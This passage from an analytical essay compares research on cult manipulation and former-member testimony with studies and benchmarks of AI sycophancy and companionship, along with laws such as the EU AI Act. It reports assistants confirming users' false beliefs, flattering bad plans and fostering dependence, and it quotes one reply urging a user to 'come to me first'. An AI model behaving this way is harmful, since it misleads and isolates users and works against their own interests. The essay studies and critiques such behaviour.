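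*Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, a 1983 study of 66 former members, also found more negative views among those who had been deprogrammed, who had themselves coerced other members to leave. Most of the 66 remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs. Yet 23 of the 66 reported serious emotional problems after leaving, although they had apparently settled down by the time of the study, an average of 3.8 years later. The sociologist James Beckford likewise found more ambivalence than anger among people who had left the church voluntarily, but many described months of confusion, shame and guilt, and nearly all had nightmares or other disturbing experiences. People can therefore suffer after leaving a group without rejecting how it influenced them, and counting only those who say "brainwashed" will miss that suffering.

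### Testimony that others could check

Some sociologists stopped treating former members as sources. In 1979 Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia called their accounts "atrocity tales" and wrote that it did not matter whether the allegations were true, because the study was about how opponents used them. Bryan Wilson, a leading scholar of sects, concluded in a 1994 booklet published by Scientology that neither researchers nor courts could readily rely on former members, because they had a motive to present themselves first as victims and then as crusaders.

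Wilson's argument applies equally to people who stay. He himself wrote in 1990 that converts learn to explain their conversion in terms that satisfy the group. Langone pointed out that nobody called current members' favorable reports "benevolence tales".

Kent and Lindquist report that Benjamin Zablocki's 1996 study compared 176 believers in new religious communities with 105 former members, using 109 members of nonreligious communes as a control group. The former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the believers or the controls. This is a good reply to the charge that former members are especially unreliable, but consistent answers can still be wrong, because a person who has settled on a false explanation of why they joined may repeat it for years.

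Court records allow a stricter check on some claims. Kent and Swanson examined two cases in which former members opposed current ones. In one, a 1995 British case, a grandmother sought custody of a child whose mother belonged to The Family, formerly the Children of God. A granddaughter of the group's founder described an exorcism so extreme that the judge, Lord Justice Ward, began to doubt her. He later read what appeared to be the group's own transcript of the event and found that she had understated it.

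Ward caught several current members lying or evading questions. One young man had told an Australian court in a recorded statement how happy he was, when he wanted to leave and did not dare tell the group's leaders. In another recording, someone asked the children whether they had heard of "silence restrictions", a punishment in which a child may not speak. No child raised a hand, not even a boy who had been punished this way.

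The other case involved the Gentle Wind Project, a group in Maine that sold "healing instruments". A couple who left after 17 years said the group had never conducted legitimate studies of the devices. The group sued them, and the parties settled. In a separate case brought by the state, a 2006 consent decree barred the group from claiming in Maine that it had tested the devices scientifically.

Two cases are enough to refute Wilson's claim that courts should never rely on former members. But they don't show that former members are usually the better witnesses, because Kent and Swanson chose the cases and Kent had long been a party to the dispute. Kent and Swanson also make a mistake that favors their side. They say that a witness whose histrionics failed to convince Ward was a current member, but he was testifying for the grandmother against the group.

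The records in both cases concerned events, such as what happened in a room or whether anyone had tested a device. No transcript could prove that brainwashing, rather than hope or friendship, had kept someone in The Family. Former members are therefore more useful as witnesses to what a group did than as judges of why it affected them.

### What users say while they are still using it

Satisfaction ratings are the equivalent of current members' testimony. A user who gives a reply a thumbs-up has usually just read it, has not seen what a more honest assistant would have written, and does not yet know how things will turn out. People often rate flattering replies highly, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' *Science* experiments did. High ratings are good evidence that users enjoyed a reply, but not that they would still approve of it if they knew more.

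In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both enjoyment and later regret in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the team's four members were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used language models to read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk.

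The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential". They consider a person disempowered to the extent that she believes false things, makes judgments that don't reflect her values, or acts against those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the grades mostly describe what a conversation could do to a user. The researchers also searched the riskier conversations for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

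| Risk | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases, share of all conversations | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

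The last column also includes moderate cases, and its percentages correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations. Risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

Assistants most commonly distorted users' beliefs by validating what users already thought, often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. They rarely invented things outright. Signs of actual harm were more frequent when users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. That fits the idea that rapport makes people easier to mislead, though people already in trouble may also form such attachments more quickly.

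These rates are rough. The model's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The results apply only to Claude, and Anthropic has an interest in how its product looks. The team did publish its grading instructions so others could repeat the work on other assistants.

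### Who regrets and who does not

Some users sent messages Claude had drafted to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating, and later regretted it. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect them, include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users rejected the way the assistant had influenced them, as the regret test requires.

People who had adopted false beliefs seldom expressed regret. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. The regret test is therefore least reliable for the people who are most deceived, because someone who is still deceived is not fully informed.

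The ratings show the same split. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that a user had acted or judged against their own values got a thumbs-up much less often than average.

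This contrast is partly a result of how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognized a distorted action by the user's regret, and a regretful user is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They recognized a distorted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come with a good rating. The higher ratings for risky conversations in general are more informative, because the risk grades did not depend on whether the user was pleased. But this was not an experiment, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and the sample includes only people who chose to give a rating.

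A developer who trained on these clicks alone would reward some harmful conversations. Anthropic's own preference model, which it trains to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, did better. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of such replies.

The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could count regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who resigned and regretted it months later would not be counted. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably minimums.

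### Case reports and controlled trials

Besides regret, another sign of harm is illness. The evidence that chatbots contribute to psychiatric illness comes mainly from individual cases, including the chat logs of people with delusions, the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, and the cases in lawsuits. Such cases can show what a chatbot said and in what order. If a log shows a chatbot turning a user's vague suspicion into a conspiracy, that is evidence that the chatbot made things worse. But mania can also keep someone up all night talking to a chatbot, and case reports do not include the many people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

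Controlled trials can establish causes, but so far they have found mostly small effects on ordinary feelings, such as the slight drop in satisfaction with social life in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Sharma and colleagues cite two more randomized trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI. The lack of benefit doesn't mean the conversations did harm, but it counts against the idea that users' satisfaction reflects lasting good.

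The trials do not contradict the case reports, because they are far too small to detect rare harms. If a month of flattering conversations triggered a delusion in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people using the flattering assistant would produce 0.1 cases on average. Researchers would need about 30,000 such users to have a 95 percent chance of observing even one case. Enrolling people at high risk of psychosis could reduce that number, but no ethics board should let researchers expose them to a flattering chatbot for that purpose.

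A hospital could study the question without exposing anyone. It could compare patients admitted for a first episode of psychosis with patients of the same age admitted for something else, and ask both groups for their chat logs from the months before they fell ill. If the chatbots had validated strange beliefs much more often in the first group, before other symptoms appeared, the case for a causal link would be stronger. The researchers would still have to account for early symptoms that had changed what people typed.

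### Regret that other people shape

The dispute over deprogramming suggests an objection to using regret at all, which is that other people can influence it. A user who reads news stories about "AI psychosis", or whose sister keeps telling her that the chatbot fooled her, may come to regret conversations that did her good. Morrin and colleagues' accounts came through a support group for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. Its members may learn from one another how to describe what happened, much as Solomon thought former members learned from the anti-cult movement.

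This is no reason to dismiss them as Wilson dismissed former members. Chat logs can confirm or refute what they say the chatbot did, as the transcript of the exorcism did for a witness in Ward's court. It is also not wrong for other people to influence regret. The woman with the lunch plan may never work out the delivery costs by herself, and a caterer who explains them helps her become fully informed. Influence becomes a problem when someone supplies the conclusion along with the facts, or makes it hard to reach a different one, as Patrick did with Epstein.

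A study could reduce this problem by giving people facts about their plans without telling them what to think of the assistant. Suppose 2,000 people bring plans for small projects they care about, and researchers randomly assign half to a warm, accurate assistant and half to a warm, flattering one. As soon as the conversation ends, everyone rates how much they would want someone to advise them in this way next time. A week later, a random half of each group receives an assessment of the plan from two people who know the business. The assessors have not seen the conversation, do not know which assistant the person used and do not mention AI. Everyone then answers the same question again. The table gives invented average answers on a seven-point scale.

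| | Right away | A week later, no assessment | A week later, after the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, accurate assistant | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Warm, flattering assistant | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

In this example, people at first prefer the flattering assistant. Waiting a week changes the ratings little, but the assessment of the plan lowers the flattering assistant's rating from 5.8 to 4.4, a drop of 1.4 points, while the accurate assistant's rating rises by 0.2. If a gloomy assessment simply put people in a bad mood, both ratings should have fallen. The 1.6-point difference between the two changes is therefore a fair estimate of how much people's approval of the flattery depended on not knowing how good the plan was.

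The researchers could also ask participants beforehand how they want an adviser to treat them, for example whether they want to hear about a serious flaw even when they sound excited. That would give each person a standard set before the assistant or the assessors had influenced them. Epstein's denunciation was also meant to bind her later self, but other people had written it for her. To avoid harm, the researchers should use low-stakes projects and make sure all participants have seen their assessments before they spend any money.

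A developer could use the later ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their satisfaction in the moment. Independent assessments cost far more than clicks, so a company could collect them for only a small sample of conversations. Even then, some users would trust the assistant over the assessors and keep rating it highly. A company that looked only at ratings would count these users among its most satisfied.

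## Scales, benchmarks and rules that combine the tests

A user who still trusts a flattering assistant will not report regret, but a developer can detect the flattery by comparing the assistant's praise with the quality of the user's plan. Affection influenced both Galanti and Molko, although only Galanti's hosts told her who they were. Because different cases need different tests, researchers and lawmakers usually look for several signs at once.

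The results of scales, benchmarks and rules depend on how they combine the signs of manipulation. Most psychological scales add up the answers, so a group that deceives nobody can still score high if it makes leaving hard. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is much narrower because it applies only when several conditions are met together. Developers' written rules usually treat any one sign as a fault. An assistant that flatters users but never isolates them could therefore get a middling score on a scale, comply with the law and break its developer's own rules.

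### Scales of abuse in groups

The best-known scale for cults comes from researchers who considered abuse the defining feature of a cult. Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994), in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, asked 308 former members of 101 groups to rate how well each of 112 statements described their group, from 1 (not at all characteristic) to 5 (very characteristic). They looked for sets of statements that the same person tended to rate similarly, and kept seven statements from each of four sets.

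| Subscale | Example of a statement | Average score (7 to 35) | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Members sacrifice their own goals | 29.3 | 0.81 |
| Exploitation | Making money is a major goal | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| Mind control | People stay because they are deceived and manipulated | 31.7 | 0.70 |
| Anxious dependency | Leaving means damnation | 26.5 | 0.72 |

The total runs from 28 to 140, and these former members averaged about 111. The subscales correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.16 to 0.36, so very different answers can produce the same total. A former member who gives the highest rating to every statement about compliance and anxious dependency and the lowest to all the others scores 84. So does one who answers "can't say/not sure" to all 28 statements, because that answer counts as 3. A later version of the scale removed the label from the middle answer.

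The way the researchers chose statements also weakened the scale as a test of isolation and concealment. To keep the subscales distinct, they dropped many statements that were related to more than one. These concerned avoiding family and friends, withholding information from prospects, recruiting by deceit, and fear of leaving. Such practices may be related to several subscales because they serve several purposes at once. The scale therefore leaves out some of the clearest signs of manipulation.

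The scale also leaves out love bombing. Chambers and colleagues describe the feeling of belonging to an elite as one of the few "carrots" among many "sticks" in the mind-control subscale. Their respondents had spent an average of nearly seven years in a group, so the statements mostly describe life after recruitment. Galanti could have answered few of them after her weekend at Camp K. Respondents also rate whether the group used "mind control" and "coercive persuasion", which assumes what a test should establish, much as the 1986 task force put manipulation into its definition of a cult.

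The scale's largest problem is how its respondents were recruited. The researchers sent questionnaires to 375 members of a national network of former cult members and about 200 people on the mailing list of the American Family Foundation, an organization that warned about cults. They also asked 153 educators and organizations to pass copies on. Most respondents had contacted the foundation or a similar group for information. Solomon and Lewis had found that former members with more of this contact took a more hostile view of their old groups, so the high scores may partly reflect how the researchers found respondents.

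Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent all former members. They argue that starting with victims was statistically cautious, because people with similar experiences give similar answers, which makes correlations harder to find. This is a reasonable defense of the subscales, but it does not show that the scale can tell an abusive group from a harmless one. The 1994 study had no comparison group. The best evidence it cites on this point is a master's thesis by Adams, which found that former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people called a cult, scored much higher on all four subscales than former members of a mainstream Christian campus group.

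Later researchers did not consistently find four subscales. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale* reports three among 61 self-identified former members of manipulative groups. According to the International Cultic Studies Association, Carmen Almendros found that four subscales fit the data better than one among 138 English speakers. A group's subscale scores are hard to interpret if the number of subscales changes with the sample.

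Almendros belongs to a circle of Spanish researchers, with Álvaro Rodríguez-Carballeira and Omar Saldaña, who went on to build new scales. Rodríguez-Carballeira et al. (2015) noted that scientists had no strong consensus on what defines psychological abuse in groups. The team's *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* found a single common factor among 138 self-identified former members of abusive groups. Scores correlated with an earlier measure of group abusiveness, which suggests the two scales measure something similar. However, people angry at their old group might score high on both.

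A newer scale measures what the members of a group did to others. In *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023), 1,480 former members of various groups answered an online questionnaire. The researchers classed 946 as victims of group psychological abuse and 534 as non-victims. Including so many non-victims is a clear improvement on surveys of victims alone, but its value for validating the scale depends on how victims are identified. If people qualify because they say the group abused them, a scale that asks about abusive acts will separate them from the others almost automatically. Court records or the testimony of people who stayed would be a more independent check.

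### The BITE model

Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became a counselor, devised BITE, the checklist most often used by the public. The name stands for control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. *BITE model* (2023), published by Hassan's organization, Freedom of Mind, says that not every controlling group uses every technique, but that some are universal, such as deception and making people afraid to leave. The checklist therefore directly covers concealment and barriers to leaving. It also covers warmth as an opening tactic. Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024) says that undue influence often begins with love bombing.

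Hassan tested the model in a doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2021), which reports a reliability of 0.98 and an internal consistency of 0.93. The study had 1,044 participants, according to a Spanish version (Hassan, 2024). The analysis found one dominant factor, which Hassan named "authoritarian control", and according to Psychiatric Times the four components reduce to nearly one.

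Those figures show that people who reported one kind of control also tended to report the others. Internal consistency can't establish validity, though Hassan takes it as evidence of that too. Someone who left a church in anger might agree with every criticism of it, and a thousand such people would give very consistent answers even if the church was merely strict. The single factor also casts doubt on the model's four headings. They may still help a worried parent remember what to ask, but high scores on all four would not be four independent pieces of evidence.

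Hassan's earlier research had the same recruitment problem as the 1994 scale. Hassan (2018), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control™*, describes an online survey of over 700 people and concludes from the reports of former Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses that both churches use specific methods of influence. People who follow a well-known critic of cults are more likely to see such a survey than people who drifted away from a church and rarely think about it. A fairer test would draw former members at random from old membership lists, as Barker did with current members, and include groups that nobody calls cults.

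### DarkBench and INTIMA

Researchers who test assistants can send the same messages to every model, so they don't need to find former members. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, written partly with the help of language models and designed to provoke six "dark patterns", a web design term for features that steer users against their own intentions, often for profit. Three language models judged the replies of 14 models, including some of their own. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with human raters, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

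| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Trying to foster a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
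| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Being slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The judges were good at recognizing dangerous content but much less reliable on sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human raters on 89 percent of the sycophancy judgments but scored 0.27 on the scale in the table. Sycophancy was rare, so a judge could agree with the raters most of the time by nearly always answering "no".

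The average across patterns hides large differences between models on individual patterns. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had almost the same overall rate, at 32 and 33 percent, but Opus tried to foster friendship in 84 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 54 percent for Sonnet. Sonnet changed the meaning of texts more often. Their similar overall rates therefore don't make them equally safe for a companion app or an editing tool.

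The 77 percent for user retention is also a poor estimate of manipulation. Kran and colleagues were especially concerned about friendliness that misrepresents what a chatbot is, but their instructions to the judges mentioned only fostering friendship in a way that could increase use. In one prompt, a user describes a terrible day and writes, "i could really use a friend right now", and a truthful, comforting reply might count as user retention. The sycophancy prompts, in contrast, can miss flattery because they mostly involve conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. A model that easily rejects those might still call a bad lunch plan brilliant.

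*INTIMA*, a companionship benchmark by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), separates some of these behaviors. The researchers analyzed 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots and used them to write 368 prompts, including one in which a user plans to name the assistant Nova. A single language model, Qwen-3, rated each reply for four behaviors that reinforce companionship: agreeing with the user even against accepted norms, claiming human-like qualities, presenting itself as better than human company, and keeping the user engaged beyond what the question requires. It also rated replies for four behaviors that set boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to a person, and for two neutral behaviors.

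All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most of all. The least common reinforcing replies were those that presented the chatbot as better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but among the least likely to set any boundary when they mentioned grief or loneliness. Kaffee and colleagues find it troubling that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable. But fewer boundaries are not always worse, since a reply to a grieving person may reasonably leave out a reminder that it comes from software.

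*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with people by applying INTIMA's labels to both. The people were volunteers and workers in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the humans on sycophantic agreement and on keeping the user engaged. Results for isolation were mixed, with some models scoring slightly lower than the humans. The human supporters were also trying to comfort someone, so the models' higher agreement scores are harder to explain as ordinary kindness. However, the models' conversations differed in content from the humans', and language models judged both.

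### Scoring whole conversations

Most of these benchmarks score one reply at a time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that a single message contains only partial information about whether a relationship has become compulsive or exclusive, so scoring individual replies largely misses these risks. "I'm here whenever you need me" is harmless after one bad day but means something different to a user who has stopped answering friends' calls.

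Earlier messages also change how a model replies. Kwok and colleagues tested simulated users who revealed more or less about themselves before sending comparable messages. In one conversation, a user mentioned a tight budget for building a loft, and GPT-4.1 praised the choice to keep it simple. After the user had revealed something painful, GPT-4.1 answered a similar remark about the budget with sympathy and "don't lose heart". If the woman with the lunch plan told her assistant on Monday how lonely she was, a test that begins with a blank conversation might not predict the assistant's reply on Tuesday.

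*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond as a user becomes more attached. Another language model played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree. Each character began with ordinary requests and, over up to 12 turns, treated the assistant as a person, expressed affection, handed decisions over to it, or did all three. In a control condition, the character did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, and two judges scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). In one reply that scored 3, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user, "come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

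The judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically, both placing Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest and an older, fast version of Grok highest. GPT-5.2's agreement makes it less likely that the Claude judge simply favored its own family. The judges' scores for individual conversations also correlated at 0.80, a level researchers commonly accept. But their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons between an escalating condition and the control.

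The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.2, disagreed because they used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude scored 52 percent of replies as 0, while GPT-5.2 did so for only 9 percent and usually gave a 1. Suppose a model firmly sets boundaries in the control condition and is neutral when the user becomes affectionate. A judge that scores these replies 0 and 1 finds an increase, while a judge that scores both 1 finds none. The gap between the highest and lowest models was sevenfold in Claude's scores but only 2.4-fold in GPT-5.2's. A developer could use the benchmark to compare models, but should not claim that a model is "seven times safer".

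The table places items from the scale and the three benchmarks under the tests they come closest to.

| Test | Group Psychological Abuse Scale | DarkBench | INTIMA | CoMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irresistible force | "Coercive persuasion" | None | None | None |
| Concealment | People stay because they are deceived | Posing as a person, altering texts | Claiming human-like qualities | Accepting that it has feelings or a body |
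| Purpose | Money or recruiting as a major goal | Favoring the developer's products | Prolonging the conversation | Starting emotional talk unprompted |
| Praise without merit | None | Reinforcing false beliefs | Agreeing against accepted norms | None |
| Isolation | Members live together | None | Claiming to be better than people | Accepting the role of a substitute for people |
| Cost of leaving | Leaving means damnation | Fostering friendship | Prolonging the conversation | Showing distress when a session ends |

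Some of these matches are loose. A reply that prolongs a conversation might be an attempt to retain the user, or it might contain a useful question. None of the benchmarks tests for irresistible force, because the users are scripts or other models and there is no person whose behavior could change. They don't measure regret either, because they record only what assistants do.

### Separating support from warmth

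*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats warmth as a matter of style and leaves it out of the score, so it neither encourages flattery by rewarding warmth nor encourages coldness by penalizing it. Three language models rate ten abilities from 1 to 10, including recognizing emotions, tolerating uncertainty and "calibrated challenge", which means acknowledging a user's feelings before questioning their view. The warm, accurate reply to the lunch plan does this by mentioning how hard a new start is before saying that the plan can't support her yet.

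The researchers tested 28 models on 500 conversations in Chinese and 500 in English. The simulated user revealed more when the model showed understanding and withdrew when it lectured or rushed. In English, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 8.27 and 8.24, while GPT-4o was second to last at 5.83. Calibrated challenge was among the weakest abilities even for the top models. Models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom. Liu and colleagues conclude that models most often failed by offering warmth, in the form of empty encouragement or forced cheerfulness, instead of useful support.

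Repeating the scoring produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. The three judges also ranked the models similarly. But the researchers did not compare these results with the judgments of counselors or other people, so the judges may consistently make the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues also report how many points a model loses for harmful habits, such as overpromising. These deductions lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.78 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the main ranking uses scores from before the deductions, so a model can rank well on its abilities while frequently overpromising. The benchmark also counts a user's growing openness as a sign that the model has earned trust. People often do open up to a good friend for that reason, but a skilled recruiter can get them to open up too.

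Using human raters would not remove every difficulty. In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), three people labeled 60 cases in which an AI agent might help someone manipulate a partner or friend. They agreed less about whether the agent had complied with a harmful request, because they had to judge the user's intent and role. Galanti and her hosts, for example, might both have asked an assistant how love bombing works. A filter that looked only for manipulative tactics could not distinguish helping an attacker from helping a victim understand what had happened.

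### Where written rules draw the line

Laws and developers' rules have to state in advance which influence is unacceptable. The table gives the key words of four texts.

| Text | Date | Key words | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applied from February 2025 | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | An impaired decision and significant harm |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Took effect January 2026 | "artificially generated and not human" | Whether users know they are talking to software |
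| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | January 2026 version | "it should not flatter" | Honesty and the user's long-term interests |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Published and revised since 2024 | "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" | Whether the reply helps the user |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the narrowest of these rules. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort someone's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can be either the objective or the effect of the techniques, so the ban can apply even if the provider did not intend harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult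 social or economic situation. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion, which they associate with openness and respect for people's autonomy, outside the ban.

Kran and colleagues summarize the Act as prohibiting techniques that persuade people into unwanted behavior or impair their free choice. Their summary omits the requirement of significant harm, which makes the ban sound much broader than it is. Most replies that fail DarkBench would be legal in Europe. There is a case for keeping the law narrower than the benchmark, because heavy fines for every excessive compliment could push companies toward cold assistants.

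American state laws on companion chatbots have focused on disclosure and on users in danger. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and at least every three hours companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires regular reminders for users of any age. Both states also require procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. These are sensible precautions, but an assistant can give the notice and still flatter its users. In the experiment on warning labels by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on flattery's influence.

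Draft rules for human-like AI services, which China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025, come closer to the tests of isolation and exit costs. They would forbid companies to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. Companies would also have to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. The pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps might break that rule, although a regulator would have to decide whether "You're leaving already?" obstructs anyone. To enforce the ban on certain design goals, the regulator would also need evidence of what a company intended.

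Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that could produce such evidence. For example, policymakers could ask whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of its assistant to see which kept more users, and whether executives' pay depends on how many messages people send. A company that knew flattery was misleading users and kept it to sell subscriptions would have a weak claim that the effect was accidental.

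Developers' own rules cover flattery whether or not it has caused harm. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection, which resembles the regret test. It also lists a warning sign that resembles the concealment test, which is influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the assistant to give constructive feedback instead of handing out praise, and since October 2025 it has included a section on supporting users' ties to other people. These rules come closer to separating warmth from flattery than the laws do, but the companies that wrote them also enforce them. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

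### The four replies to the lunch plan

Applying INTIMA's labels, Article 5 and Anthropic's constitution to the replies the woman might have received makes the differences clearer. The entries below are a plausible reading, and another rater might disagree with some of them.

| Reply | INTIMA | Article 5 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, accurate | Useful information, perhaps human-like qualities | Allowed | Acceptable |
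| Warm, flattering | Sycophancy and human-like qualities | Probably allowed | Not acceptable |
| Cold, accurate | Useful information | Allowed | Honest, but lacking in care |
| Cold, flattering | Sycophancy | Probably allowed | Not acceptable |

Article 5 probably allows both flattering replies, even if the woman resigns and runs out of money. Losing her income could be significant harm, but a regulator would also have to show that the praise was a manipulative or deceptive technique that seriously impaired her decision. One mistaken compliment is unlikely to be enough. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the company had trained the assistant to praise people in her position, knowing that many would resign.

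The flattery is a fault under both INTIMA and the constitution, but they differ on warmth. A strict rater using INTIMA might count "I can see how much work went into this" as a claim to human-like qualities. The warm, accurate reply would then have one behavior that reinforces companionship, the same number as the cold, flattering reply, which agrees with a bad plan. A rater who added up the labels would give the most helpful reply the same score as one that could cost the woman her savings. Under DarkBench's instructions, the warm, accurate reply might even look worse, since its sympathy could count as fostering friendship.

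A developer could avoid this by scoring the advice and the tone separately. One rater would see only the claims about the plan, with any friendly or unfriendly wording removed, and check them against a caterer's assessment. Another would rate the warmth of the full reply without knowing whether the plan was good. The two accurate replies would then get the same score for advice, whatever their tone, and the developer could choose the warmer one.
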